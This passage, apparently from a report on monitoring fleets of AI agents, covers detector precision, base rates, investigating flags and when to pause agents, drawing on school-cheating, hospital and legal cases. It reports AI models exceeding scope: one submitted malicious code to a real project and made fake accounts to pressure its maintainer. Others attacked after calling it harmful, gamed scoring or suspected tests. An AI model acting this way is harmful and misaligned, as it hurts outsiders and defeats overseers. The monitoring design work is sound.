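| 1 in 1,000 | 6% | 35% |
| 2 in 1,000 | 11% | 52% |
| 1 in 100 | 38% | 85% |
| 5 in 100 | 76% | 97% |

Review improves precision less if the same oddities mislead both the monitor and the reviewer. The monitor might flag an honest agent for working in an uncommon style, and a reviewer suspicious of that style might confirm the flag. If the reviewer wrongly confirms 5 of the 10 honest agents instead of 1, the likelihood ratio of the review is 0.9 / 0.5, or 1.8, and precision rises only to 18%. If the reviewer confirms honest and misbehaving agents equally often, precision stays at 11%.

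Testing the reviewer on ordinary agents would probably not reveal whether it tends to suspect the same honest agents that the monitor flags. A reviewer with a 10% false positive rate would wrongly suspect about 100 of the 998 honest agents, whether the monitor had flagged 1 of those 100 or 5. The operator needs to measure the reviewer's errors on honest agents that the monitor has already flagged.

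Real detectors make overlapping mistakes. Naagarajan and Streif compared a detector that reads activations with one that reads the agent's text, on 144 failed runs. The activation detector missed 64 and the text detector missed 54. They both missed 36 of the same runs, compared with about 24 if their misses had been independent. The test had too few successful runs to measure whether their false alarms overlap as much.

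Repeated flags from one monitor are even less independent. A legitimate habit that causes a flag in March will probably cause another in April. An operator who multiplied the odds by 60 each month would soon be certain that an honest agent was misbehaving.

### Error rates in published tests

Naagarajan and Streif also calculated how often their detector's flags would be correct if failures were less common than in their test. They used the version that combines the activation and text signals with a check for tool errors, which caught 63.2% of failed runs at a false positive rate of 10%. About 98% of its flags in the test were correct, but 144 of the 165 runs had failed. If only 5% of runs failed, 25% of flags would be correct, and if 1% failed, 6% would be. Lowering the false positive rate to 5% would raise those figures to 38% and 10%, but the detector would then catch only 57.6% of failed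 runs.

These figures are rough because the 10% false positive rate comes from just 2 flagged runs out of 21 successful ones. The rate on new successful runs could easily be 3% or 25%, which would make precision about 53% or 12% if 5% of runs fail. The detector is also designed to detect failed runs, and since most failures aren't misbehavior, its precision for misbehavior would be lower still. Naagarajan and Streif sensibly recommend using it to rank runs for human review.

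AI models are an obvious choice for the second review because they can read far more trajectories than people can. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 of them on 3,010 cases. Half the cases contained misbehavior, such as insecure code, giving in to a user's wrong suggestion, or gaming the scoring. The other half were acceptable answers to the same requests. In one version of the test, the models gave only a verdict. In another, they also had to quote evidence for any misbehavior they reported. The table gives the results for four models and the likelihood ratios calculated from those results.

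| Model | Missed, verdict only | False alarms, verdict only | Likelihood ratio | Missed, with evidence | False alarms, with evidence | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15% | 36% | 2.4 | 7% | 58% | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 36% | 32% | 2.0 | 25% | 50% | 1.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17% | 41% | 2.0 | 13% | 53% | 1.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 30% | 39% | 1.8 | 20% | 36% | 2.2 |

Asking for evidence made all four models miss fewer cases of misbehavior. For three of them, it also increased false alarms so much that an alarm was less likely to mean misbehavior. Across all 22 models, those that missed fewer cases tended to raise more false alarms.

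With the error rates in the table, Gemini 2.5 Flash would be a weak second reviewer for the fleet. Its likelihood ratio of 2.4 would raise precision from 11% to 22%, whereas the reviewer assumed earlier would raise it to 52%. The test may be harder than reviewing ordinary work, because in the gaming cases the researchers added temptations to the requests, such as a bonus for finishing today, and even an honest answer to such a request can look suspicious. Some other models, including Grok 4 Fast, raised far fewer false alarms, and newer models may do better still.

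### How rare misbehavior is

Yang and colleagues chose to make half of their test cases misbehavior, so we can't get a base rate from their test. The fleet's rate of 2 in 1,000 is invented. Counts of real incidents published in 2026 vary too widely to be much help either.

Anthropic found six break-ins in 141,006 runs of its hacking tests, or about 1 in 23,500. If the six were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 in 11,000 to 1 in 64,000, but four came from the same test, so the uncertainty is larger. By contrast, Claude Mythos 5 exceeded its intended scope in 9 of the UK AI Security Institute's 43 runs, or about 1 in 5.

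If a monitor with a likelihood ratio of 60 flagged a run, the flag would have about a 0.25% chance of being correct at Anthropic's rate and a 94% chance at the Institute's. Both rates come from hacking tests, where the model's job was to attack something, so neither is a good guess for agents that write summaries or debug software. The rates also include only the incidents that someone noticed.

The base rate also depends on whether the operator counts agents or runs. If 2 of the fleet's 1,000 agents each misbehave in one of their 400 monthly tasks, the base rate is 2 in 1,000 for agents but 2 in 400,000 for runs. A monitor that scores runs separately and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones would raise about 4,000 false flags a month. To raise only 10, it would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 40,000. Scoring each agent's whole month avoids this problem, but a single bad run may then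 go unnoticed among 399 good ones.

Axelsson called the base rates in the office example "subjective" and wanted future research to measure them. Until an operator can measure its fleet's base rate, a range reflects the uncertainty better than a single figure. If between 0.02% and 2% of the fleet's agents could be misbehaving, the monitor's precision is between 1% and 55%.

### Cheating teachers in Chicago

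Few organizations have checked whether the people they flagged statistically had done something wrong. Chicago's public schools did so in 2002, with the economists Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt. The schools gave about 100,000 children a standardized test every spring, and some teachers raised scores by changing the children's answers. *Rotten Apples* (Jacob and Levitt, 2003) estimates that teachers or administrators cheated seriously in at least 4% to 5% of elementary classrooms a year. Education Next's *To Catch a Cheat* gives 3% to 6% for any one exam. These estimates come from the detection method itself, so they don't independently test it.

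A class's scores can rise sharply because the teacher cheated or because the teacher is very good. Jacob and Levitt (2002), in *Catching Cheating Teachers*, distinguished the two cases by looking at the children's answers. They estimated how likely each child was to give each answer, using the child's past scores and background. Then they looked for four patterns: blocks of identical answers from several children, answers that were too alike across the whole class, unusual agreement on just a few questions, and children who got hard questions right but easy ones wrong.

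Three to four weeks after the original test, specially trained staff from the school system's accountability office retested 117 classes with a different version and guarded the answer sheets closely. Of these classes, 76 were under suspicion, including 51 with both suspicious answers and large gains. The 41 controls were 17 classes with large gains but no suspicious answers, which suggested good teaching, and 24 classes chosen at random.

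| Classes | Change in reading score on the retest | Change in math score on the retest |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicious answers and large gains | −16.2 | −10.7 |
| Suspicious answers, ordinary gains | −8.8 | −10.5 |
| Large gains, no suspicious answers | +0.5 | −3.3 |
| Chosen at random (both subjects combined) | −2.3 | −2.3 |

A typical child gains about 15 points in a year, so the most suspicious classes lost more than a year's progress in reading. The controls make it unlikely that the children tried less hard the second time. Math provides the fairest comparison, because the most suspicious classes and the good teachers' classes had almost the same gain over the previous year (30.0 and 28.8 points). A score based only on the size of the gain would have been almost the same for both groups, but the suspicious classes lost about three times as many points on the second test.

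More than 80% of the most suspicious classes lost over 7 points in reading, while no good teacher's class lost more than 7. If all the classes that lost over 7 points had cheated, precision was at least 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. With a base rate of 4%, or odds of 1 to 24, that implies a likelihood ratio of nearly 100. This calculation is rough because it relies on 17 control classes and a fall in scores isn't proof of cheating. The schools began investigating 29 classes with particularly large falls, but the investigations were still under way when the paper appeared.

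The retest provides much less evidence about recall. With a base rate of 4%, only about one of the 24 randomly chosen classes would have been cheating, which is too few to show how many cheating classes the method missed.

### Hospital risk scores in England

The Care Quality Commission, which inspects English hospitals, tried a more general approach. Its Intelligent Monitoring tool used about 150 indicators for each hospital trust, from death rates and waiting times to the share of staff vaccinated against flu. Each indicator scored 0 for no evidence of risk, 1 for risk or 2 for elevated risk, in most cases based on how far the trust was from the norm or a target. The tool added the scores with equal weight and divided the sum by the highest possible total.

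Griffiths, Beaussier and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Monitoring?*, compared these risk scores with the results of 103 later inspections by large teams of experts.

| | Performing poorly | Performing well |
|---|---|---|
| High risk (top three of six bands) | 39 | 11 |
| Low risk (bottom three bands) | 43 | 10 |

The tool was no better than choosing trusts at random. Its precision was 78%, meaning that 78% of the trusts it rated high risk were performing poorly, but so were 81% of those it rated low risk and 80% of all the trusts inspected. Its recall was 48% and its false positive rate 52%, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 0.9.

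The tool did slightly better at finding the 13 trusts that inspectors rated "Inadequate", the lowest rating. Its highest-risk band contained 6 of the 13 and 21 of the other 90. This is a likelihood ratio of about 2, though the difference could be due to chance. Inspectors who visited only the trusts in that band would have missed 7 of the 13.

Griffiths and colleagues couldn't tell from their data why the scores failed. They suggested that weighting the indicators equally hid the useful ones, that figures for a whole trust concealed problems in parts of it, that the inspectors' ratings were unreliable, or that the tool and the inspectors were assessing different things.

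The equal weights could hide a serious problem. With 150 indicators, the highest possible total is 300. A trust at elevated risk on five measures of patient deaths, and at no risk on the other 145 indicators, would score 10 out of 300, or 3.3%, and fall in the second-lowest band. A trust with a mild risk on 22 unrelated indicators would score 7.3% and fall in the highest band. King's College London's *Improving big data to identify failing hospitals* reports that the regulator later replaced the tool with Insight, after examining which indicators were most strongly related to inspectors' ratings.

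### A specific sign or general unusualness

The most likely reason for the difference between Chicago and England is that the Chicago method looked for marks that cheating leaves and good teaching doesn't. When a teacher fills in correct answers, a child can easily appear to solve the hardest problems while failing simple ones. Of the four patterns, this one best predicted losses on the retest. Classes in the top 1% for it lost about 10 points more than classes with ordinary answers, holding the other three patterns constant. Identical blocks of answers look like stronger evidence of cheating but predicted much smaller losses. In England, a trust could be unusual on many of the 150 indicators for reasons unrelated to bad care.

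The two cases differ in other ways, so comparing them doesn't isolate this cause. The Chicago retest measured the same skills as the original test, whereas the English inspectors judged things that the indicators might not capture. Poor performance was also so common among the trusts that there was little to single out. Still, the likelihood ratio gives a reason to expect specific signs to do better. A sign is useful to the extent that misbehavior produces it more often than honest work does, however rare the sign is overall.

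Opening many outside files is a weak sign of misbehavior in the fleet because agents also do it when debugging. A stronger sign might be reading another project's customer records and then messaging an unfamiliar outside address in the same task. Suppose 30% of misbehaving agents and 1 in 10,000 honest agents do this in a given month. The likelihood ratio is then 3,000, and if 2 in 1,000 agents are misbehaving, about 86% of the flags would be correct.

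The trade-off is lower recall, since this check misses the other 70% of misbehaving agents. Specific checks also fail on misbehavior that nobody anticipated. Axelsson describes a large test in which intrusion detectors that looked for known attacks caught a much smaller share of new ones. Yang and colleagues found something similar when they trained a small AI model to recognize insecure code. After training, it missed almost no insecure code, down from 59%, with a false alarm rate of 3%. But it then missed 86% of the cases in which a model had gamed a coding task, more than before the training.

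An operator can reasonably run both kinds of check if it keeps their flags separate. A flag for sending customer records outside deserves attention within minutes, while a flag for an unusual number of outside files can wait for routine review. If the operator combines both into one risk score, as the English regulator did with its indicators, the weak signs may obscure the strong one.

### Measuring the rates in a working fleet

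The false positive rate is the easiest to estimate. Because nearly all the agents are honest, it is close to the share of agents that the monitor flags. If the monitor flags 11 of 1,000 agents, its false positive rate can't be much above 1.1%. If the operator is right that only 2 agents are misbehaving, precision can't exceed 2 in 11, or 18%, even if the monitor flags both.

To measure precision, the operator investigates every flag, or a random sample of them, and counts how many are correct. At the rates assumed for the fleet, a month would produce about 11 flags, of which only one or two would be correct, too few for a reliable estimate. A year would produce about 134 flags, of which about 14 would be correct, for a precision of about 10% with a margin of error of about 5 percentage points.

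Recall is harder to estimate because it depends on the misbehavior that the monitor missed. The operator can estimate how much was missed by reviewing a random sample of unflagged monthly records. Over the year, the monitor would leave about 11,900 records unflagged, and about 10 of them would involve misbehavior. Suppose the operator reviews 1,200 of these and finds one case. That is about a tenth of the unflagged records, so the operator would estimate 10 missed cases. With 14 cases caught, the estimated recall is 14 / 24, or 58%. But the sample could easily have contained no cases or two by chance, and the estimate would then have been 100% or 41%.

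The same number of reviews should find more missed cases if the operator samples more heavily where those cases are likely, such as just below the limit. If the operator reviews half of the agents there and one in 20 of the rest, each case found just below the limit counts as 2 in the estimated total, and each case found elsewhere counts as 20. The rest still need some reviews, because they will include any agent whose misbehavior looks ordinary.

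The reviewers must also be accurate. An AI reviewer with a false alarm rate of 36% would raise about 430 false alarms on the 1,200 records, and people would have to sort through them to find the one real case. If the reviewers miss some misbehavior, the monitor's recall will look better than it is.

Planting known cases is quicker. If the operator secretly instructs 100 test agents to misbehave and the monitor flags 60, the monitor's recall for that kind of misbehavior is probably between 50% and 70%. Someone who doesn't know how the monitor works should design the cases, because otherwise the cases may resemble what the monitor is already built to detect.

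Planted cases can also help estimate the base rate. If the monitor catches 60% of them and investigators confirm 14 real cases over the year, there were probably about 14 / 0.6, or 23, real cases in the 12,000 monthly records, a base rate of about 0.2%. The random sample provides a check on this estimate. If the planted cases are realistic, the 1,200 reviews should turn up about one missed case. If they turn up five, the monitor has probably missed about 50 cases and its recall is nearer 22%, which means the planted misbehavior was much easier to detect than real misbehavior.

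## Investigating a flag and deciding what it justifies

At the rates assumed for the fleet, only about 11% of flagged agents are misbehaving, so most investigations should end with an innocent explanation. Investigators who start by looking for something the agent did wrong may miss that explanation, because almost any long trajectory contains a few odd steps. Researchers who monitor hospitals recommend considering individual conduct last, after other possible explanations.

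### From the data to the individual

*Using SPC in Healthcare*, a guide to charts that separate chance variation from variation with a particular cause, describes an order of inquiry that Mohammed Mohammed and colleagues proposed in 2004. Investigators check the data first, then the case mix, the hospital's structure and resources, the process of care, and only then the staff who provided it. Skipping the earlier checks is risky because, as *Use and misuse of process and outcome data in managing performance* (Lilford, Mohammed and colleagues, 2004) describes, people often read too much into comparisons of death rates, and capricious sanctions can follow.

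Each step has an equivalent for agents.

| Step | In a hospital | In a fleet of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Data | A clerk entered the wrong code | The monitor logged one event twice |
| Case mix | The patients were sicker | The company assigned unusual tasks |
| Resources | The ward had too few nurses | The agent had different tools or permissions |
| Process | The ward followed a poor procedure | The instructions led to the behavior |
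| Individual | A doctor or nurse acted badly | The model acted badly, given everything above |

Agent A no longer stands out among the debugging agents, but agent B does. B opened outside files in 36 tasks last month. The average for its role is 18 and the standard deviation is 4.1, so B's score is 4.4.

Four of the 36 tasks are duplicates, because the log starts a new entry whenever a crashed task restarts. B also worked on faults that spanned several projects, and a typical debugging agent would have opened outside files in 25 of those tasks, which accounts for another 7. B's search tool covers the whole company by default, which accounts for 3 more, and a user's template told B to check every project that relied on a certain library, which accounts for 2.

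The remaining excess is 2 tasks, far too few to attract attention on their own. But in both, B opened payroll files unrelated to the fault it was fixing. The investigator finds this only by reading the tasks that the other explanations don't cover.

This order saves work, since a logging fault is usually quick to check and studying B's reasons for a task that never happened is pointless. It also makes people more willing to help. *Using SPC in Healthcare* quotes a 2004 paper by Rogers and colleagues, who thought doctors would accept monitoring only if it avoided blame and systematically explored possible reasons for poor results. An agent's cooperation doesn't depend on this, but the engineers who configured it may be slow to hand over evidence of their own mistakes.

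An operator doesn't have to follow the same order when deciding how to limit the damage. If B might be copying payroll data, it makes sense to pause B before checking the log for duplicates.

### The doctors flagged after Shipman

In *Following Shipman* (2003), Paul Aylin and colleagues at Imperial College London tested whether monitoring death rates could have exposed murders by the family doctor Harold Shipman sooner. They applied CUSUM charts to yearly deaths from 1993 to 1999 in five English health authorities. They had to link the national death register to each practice's patient list, according to Digital Health's *Data Improvements Essential to Make GP Monitoring Work* (2003).

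The news report *Shipman repeat* says that 33 doctors crossed the researchers' limit, which they said had a 97% detection rate and a 5% false alarm rate. A stricter limit, designed to detect a rise of four standard deviations, flagged 12 of the 1,009 doctors, including Shipman. Aylin concluded that the charts would have detected Shipman before 1998, the year the killings ended. The data start 18 years after the first murders, so they can't show how much sooner monitoring could have detected him.

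If none of the other 11 was a murderer, the stricter limit had a precision of 1 in 12. Even that overstates the precision to expect in general, because the researchers knew that their data included Shipman. In most areas, all the flags would have been false.

Five of the 11 worked in West Sussex. In *An investigation into GPs with high patient mortality rates*, Billett, Kendall and Old (2005) examined why these doctors' patient death rates were high. They first improved the adjustment for patients' age, which had used only three broad bands, and added one for sex. All five doctors still had significantly more deaths than expected. The investigators then looked at where the patients had died.

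| Doctor | Deaths in the flagged year | Expected deaths | Died in a nursing home or private hospital | Died in a residential home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 34 | 10% | 54% |
| 2 | 41 | 18 | 61% | 7% |
| 3 | 50 | 21 | 60% | 0% |
| 4 | 59 | 41 | 29% | 34% |
| 5 | 57 | 33 | 30% | 21% |

Across West Sussex, 22% of deaths occurred in nursing homes and private hospitals. Doctor 1's share was lower, but more than half of the doctor's patients who died had been in residential homes, where people are also likely to be old and frail. Over the five doctors, 61% of deaths occurred in nursing homes, private hospitals or residential homes. Billett and colleagues concluded that the doctors probably had many care-home patients. Investigations of other doctors flagged in the pilot reached the same conclusion.

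This is the most likely explanation, but the evidence for it is incomplete. Nobody had recorded how many care-home residents each doctor looked after, so the investigators couldn't calculate how many deaths to expect among those residents. A doctor who neglected or harmed care-home patients would also have had many deaths there. For this reason, Billett and colleagues warned against accepting a "nursing-home effect" without knowing how good the care in the homes was.

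They also had two experienced doctors read the notes of 153 patients whose death certificates the five had signed. The reviewers found no evidence of poor practice. In 39 cases, though, neither reviewer would have been sure enough to sign the certificate, mainly because the notes contained too little information. Only one of those 39 files adequately described the patient's care in the final illness. The reviewers knew which doctors were under investigation and read no notes from other doctors for comparison.

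The inquiry was slow and expensive, partly because the patient database lacked the most important fact. An operator of AI agents can avoid this problem by recording facts that are likely to explain a flag innocently, such as which tasks involve shared code, before the monitor flags an agent.

People can also get into the habit of explaining flags innocently. According to *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system*, alerts from a later Imperial system were critical in starting the investigation of Stafford Hospital, where care had failed badly. The trust that ran the hospital had attributed its high death rate to how it coded its records. That is a claim about the data, which is checked first in the order of inquiry, and it should have been tested like any other claim.

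### Replaying a task with one thing changed

An operator can return copies of an agent to the same point in a task, change one factor, and see whether they behave differently. Nobody can run this test on a doctor, because the same case can't be repeated.

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used this method on the most serious case from their July 2026 hacking tests. According to the *Incident Report*, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems, so in this case a deviation pointed to real misbehavior. Claude Mythos 5 was supposed to break into a simulated network, but instead it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

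The testers had made mistakes too. Cyber Daily reports that the testers had given the models tasks with no apparent solution, which pushed them toward more extreme methods. The testers also hadn't told the models to avoid social engineering (manipulating people to gain access), because it hadn't been clear that models with alignment training needed to be told. Investigators who looked only at the set-up and instructions would have blamed the testers alone.

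Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then examined the model in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. On long tasks, software periodically condenses an agent's earlier work into a summary, from which the agent continues. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, or that the model was on the real internet. They then let the model continue, while a simulator with no internet access produced the results of its tool calls.

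With all 16 statements in place, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25. Because the samples are small, the true rates could be as low as about 86% in the first case and as high as about 31% in the second, but chance can't explain the difference. The missing instruction was therefore an important cause. The model's own conduct was another, because it should have stopped when it learned that its target was a real stranger.

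The model could recognize the harm. When the researchers asked separate copies about the situation, most said that an attack would be harmful and out of scope once about four statements had been added, but copies that resumed the task attacked anyway.

The researchers also ran the same task with other models. Five of the other six models in the main comparison frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people. Only Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked. The size of this inconsistency depends on the question, and when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, it was clear only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

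A wider test used 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 in none. The last two would have the same deviation score, but they gave different reasons for not trying. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope, while GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles. GPT-5.5's rate might therefore rise if an operator gave it better tools.

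Replay measures how often copies of an agent do something from a given starting point, which isn't quite the same as finding out why the original did it. The starting point here also differed from the real one, because the summary the model had written called real people "personas", and the researchers replaced such words with neutral ones before making any other change. They restarted the model just before the attack, so the result doesn't show whether the same information would have stopped it from planning the attack hours earlier.

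Another difficulty is that a model may realize it is in a replay. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of the main comparison for this reason. In the wider test, it stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. Newer Anthropic models attacked less than Mythos 5, but they suspected much more often that someone was testing their alignment, so their better behavior may not carry over to real work. Mythos 5 raised that suspicion in only 2% of runs, which makes its results easier to interpret.

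For agent B, the operator could replay each of the two payroll tasks 20 times with the user's template and 20 times without it. If B opens payroll files in most runs with the template and in none without it, the template is the cause. If B opens them about equally often either way, the operator should try another model next.

### Unusual billing with a lawful explanation

An operator may have to decide what to do before an investigation is finished, when the flag is the only evidence. American courts face a similar question when someone alleges fraud on the basis of unusual statistics. In *Integra Med Analytics v. Baylor Scott & White Health* (Fifth Circuit, 2020), Integra Med, a company suing on the government's behalf, accused a chain of about twenty Texas hospitals of making $61.8 million in false claims. Medicare pays a hospital more if a patient has certain serious complications, and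 Integra Med found that Baylor recorded three of these (a brain disorder, respiratory failure and severe malnutrition) far more often than other hospitals. It said that differences in patients, doctors and region couldn't explain the gap.

The judges upheld the dismissal of the suit. Medicare had changed its coding rules in 2007 and told hospitals that there was nothing wrong with taking full advantage of them, provided that medical records supported the codes. Baylor might have adapted sooner than its competitors. Integra Med's own figures fitted this explanation, because other hospitals' rates were rising toward Baylor's every year. By 2017 they recorded severe malnutrition more often than Baylor had in 2015.

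That trend is weaker evidence of innocence than it may seem, since other hospitals would also have caught up if they had copied a profitable kind of overbilling. But the judges didn't have to decide which had happened, because under the rules for such suits, allegations fail if they fit an obvious lawful explanation as well as they fit fraud. In the terms used for the fleet, if honest early adopters are as likely as fraudsters to have a high rate, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the high rate is no evidence of fraud, however extreme it is.

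The Fifth Circuit accepted that statistics can support a fraud claim when paired with particular details. Integra Med had a witness, a former medical coder who described pressure to "code unethically", but the complaint didn't say what the instructions were. The judges contrasted this with another case, in which a physical therapist recalled being told to record 15 minutes for an evaluation that took 45.

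The opinion isn't binding precedent, though the Supreme Court declined to review it in December 2020, as Jones Day's *Supreme Court Leaves Fifth Circuit False Claims Act Ruling Intact* (2021) reports. The opinion concerned only whether the suit could go ahead, which would have let Integra Med demand Baylor's internal records. An operator already has its agents' records, so a flag too weak to start a lawsuit can still be a good reason to read a trajectory.

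### The case of Lucia de Berk

Lucia de Berk, a Dutch nurse, spent more than six years in prison after investigators treated a statistical coincidence as a sign of murder. In 2001 a baby died unexpectedly at the hospital in The Hague where she worked, and colleagues noticed that she had been present at many other deaths and resuscitations. An expert at her trial put the probability of her being present at so many by chance at 1 in 342 million. The court sentenced her to life in prison in 2003. An appeal court upheld the sentence the next year, saying it had not relied on the calculation. After a review of the medical evidence, another court acquitted her in 2010.

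The calculation multiplied the probabilities from different wards, which makes almost any nurse look guilty after enough wards. A nurse with an average record on each of 20 wards has a probability of about 0.5 on each, and 0.5²⁰ is about one in a million. The calculation also assumed that all innocent nurses have the same chance of being on duty during an incident. The statisticians Richard Gill, Piet Groeneboom and Peter de Jong later showed that correcting the data and allowing for ordinary differences between nurses could raise the probability to about 1 in 25.

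The way the hospital gathered its data introduced a bias that no formula could have corrected. Staff looked for suspicious incidents after they had begun to suspect the nurse Lucia de Berk, and her presence helped make an incident seem suspicious. The Royal Statistical Society's 2022 guidance, *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?*, advises that the people who judge whether a death is suspicious shouldn't know who was on duty. It also recommends looking for other causes of a cluster of deaths and involving statisticians early.

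Suppose every debugging agent has 10 ambiguous tasks a month. A reviewer who knows that the monitor flagged B might call 6 of B's tasks suspicious, but only 2 of another agent's. B then appears three times as bad as its peers only because it was flagged. To prevent this, the operator can mix B's tasks with those of unflagged agents and remove the names. Reviewers read the West Sussex doctors' notes without this safeguard, although no accusation resulted.

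### Blame based on statistics alone

Even a correct calculation from good data may be the wrong kind of evidence for blaming someone. In *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986), the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson imagined a driver whom a taxi forces off the road at night. Red Cab owns six in ten of the town's taxis, so there is a 60% chance that one of its taxis was responsible. Civil courts normally require only that a claim be more likely true than false, yet most people think it would be wrong to make Red Cab pay. Thomson argued that proper evidence has a suitable causal connection to the event. If a witness saw a red taxi, the taxi's color caused the testimony, but Red Cab's share of the town's taxis has no such connection to the accident.

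In *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (2012), David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher instead tested whether evidence is sensitive, meaning that it would probably have been different if the accused hadn't done the act. Market share fails this test, since Red Cab would have had 60% of the taxis whoever caused the accident. They cared about sensitivity because of incentives. If a company pays according to its market share, driving carefully doesn't reduce what it pays. They didn't think courts should value sensitivity for its own sake, especially if it made verdicts less accurate.

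A deviation score is better evidence than market share, because it depends on what the agent itself did. But it can still fail the sensitivity test. If B had left the payroll files alone, it would have opened outside files in 34 tasks instead of 36. Its score would have been 3.9, and the monitor would have flagged it anyway. The log entries for the payroll files pass the test, because they wouldn't exist if B hadn't opened the files.

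One reply to both arguments is that all evidence is ultimately statistical. Frederick Schauer argued in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003) that people overrate direct evidence such as eyewitness testimony, which is also only probably right. A court that relied on witnesses who are right 70% of the time, and refused to use statistics that are right 95% of the time, would make about 30 mistakes in 100 cases instead of 5. Brian Hedden and Mark Colyvan (2019) also defend the view that legal standards of proof are probability thresholds.

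The dispute matters less for software than for people. Suppose an outsider took over 95 of the 100 agents on a server and erased the logs. The operator would have the same evidence against the five agents that were not taken over as against the rest, but should obviously pause all 100. It would be harder to justify disciplining the 100 employees who used those agents because each was 95% likely to have let the outsider in. At least five would be innocent, and they could not have avoided punishment by acting differently.

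### When to act

How probable misbehavior must be before an operator acts depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let p be the probability that the agent is misbehaving, W the cost of acting against an honest agent, and N the cost of doing nothing about a misbehaving one. The expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × W, and the expected cost of doing nothing is p × N. Acting is cheaper when

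p > W / (W + N)

If an unnecessary pause does 1 unit of harm and failing to stop a misbehaving agent does 50, pausing an agent is justified when its probability of misbehaving is above 1/51, or about 2%. Flagged agents in the fleet have an 11% chance of misbehaving, so pausing them is justified. On average, the operator does 10 units of harm by pausing 10 honest agents and prevents 60 units by pausing 1.2 misbehaving ones.

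The same flag doesn't justify every response. In this table the costs of the other responses are also invented.

| Response | Cost if the agent is honest | Cost of not doing it if the agent is misbehaving | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the trajectory | 0.1 | 50 | 0.2% |
| Pause the agent | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| Remove its broad permissions for a month | 10 | 50 | 17% |
| Retire it and report its user for misconduct | 200 | 50 | 80% |

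If the probability of misbehavior is 11%, the operator should read the trajectory and pause the agent, but not yet remove its permissions. An independent review that raised the probability to 52% would justify removing them, but not reporting the user.

Pausing the agent also makes a verdict harder to justify, because a paused agent can do little further harm. The 50 is the harm from leaving a misbehaving agent at work while waiting for better evidence. If pausing reduces that harm to 2, the threshold for retiring the agent and reporting its user rises from 80% to 200/202, or 99%. So the operator can pause the agent quickly on weak evidence and then take the time to work through the order of inquiry.

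The threshold for a pause is low enough to cause trouble if the estimates of harm are wrong. At exactly 1/51, the operator pauses 50 honest agents for each misbehaving one. That may be fine if the agents write summaries, but pausing half of the debugging agents at once could leave the company unable to repair its software, so each of those pauses does far more than 1 unit of harm. A pause may also prevent only part of the harm from misbehavior. If it prevents half, N falls to 25 and the threshold rises to about 4%.

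The base rate is uncertain too. With the monitor's likelihood ratio of 60, a flagged agent reaches the 2% threshold only if at least about 1 in 3,000 agents is misbehaving. An operator who thinks misbehavior is rarer than that should read flagged trajectories before pausing any agents.

*Using hospital mortality rates to judge hospital performance* similarly argues that there is nothing wrong with collecting death rates, but that basing sanctions or rewards on them is unjust. It also argues that a hospital's death rate does not show where any problem lies. B's score of 4.4 has the same limitation. It was a good reason to pause B and read its log, but any report against the user would have to be based on the two payroll tasks and what the user had asked B to do.

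## How monitoring for deviation pushes agents to conform

An operator who pauses or retires agents for being unusual penalizes deviation, whether or not the agents have done anything wrong. The fleet may then become more uniform and the monitor raise fewer flags, and the operator could easily mistake the drop in flags for better behavior.

Monitoring for deviation can make a fleet more uniform if the agents adapt to it, as a doctor might prescribe less after a warning. An AI agent can adapt if its instructions mention the monitor or if it keeps notes that include past flags. The operator may also correct or remove outliers, which makes the fleet more uniform even if the agents have no information about the monitor. Or the operator may train new models, or choose between versions, in a way that favors behavior that raised few flags. This doesn't change existing agents, but it makes the next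 fleet more like the agents that looked ordinary.

### A simple model of the pressure

Suppose an agent's own evidence favors an action s, the group's average is m, and the agent chooses the action x that minimizes

(x − s)² + k(x − m)²

The first term is the cost of departing from its evidence. The second is the penalty for departing from its peers, and k is the weight of that penalty. The minimum is at

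x = (s + km) / (1 + k)

When k = 0, the agent follows its evidence, and as k grows, its choice moves toward the average. Its distance from the average is (s − m) / (1 + k), so at k = 1 every honest difference is halved.

Agents in the fleet open outside files in an average of 8 tasks a month. Suppose agent C's work requires them in 16. At k = 1, it opens them in 12 and does four tasks without a file it needed. Agent D needs them in 2 tasks but opens them in 5, because a very low count also looks odd. If the agents' needs average 8, the fleet's average stays at 8, so an operator who tracked only the average would not notice these changes.

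The trouble gets worse when the operator updates the limits. Ignoring chance, suppose honest agents' needs vary around 8 tasks with a standard deviation of 4. A limit of 3 standard deviations is then 20 tasks, and an agent with 16 scores 2. Under pressure at k = 1, the standard deviation falls to 2, and if the operator re-estimates the limit from the new counts, the limit drops to 14. An agent that still opens all the files it needs in 16 tasks now scores 4 and raises a flag, although neither the agent nor its work has changed. Agent C, which cut back from 16 to 12, scores 2, the same as it would have scored at 16 before the pressure.

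If the penalty depends on the deviation score instead of the number of tasks, the pressure also feeds on itself. Halving the standard deviation doubles the score for any given distance, and because the model squares the distance, k quadruples. The standard deviation falls from 4 to 2, then to 0.8, then to 0.15. It can settle only at a value σ that satisfies

σ = 4 / (1 + 16k / σ²)

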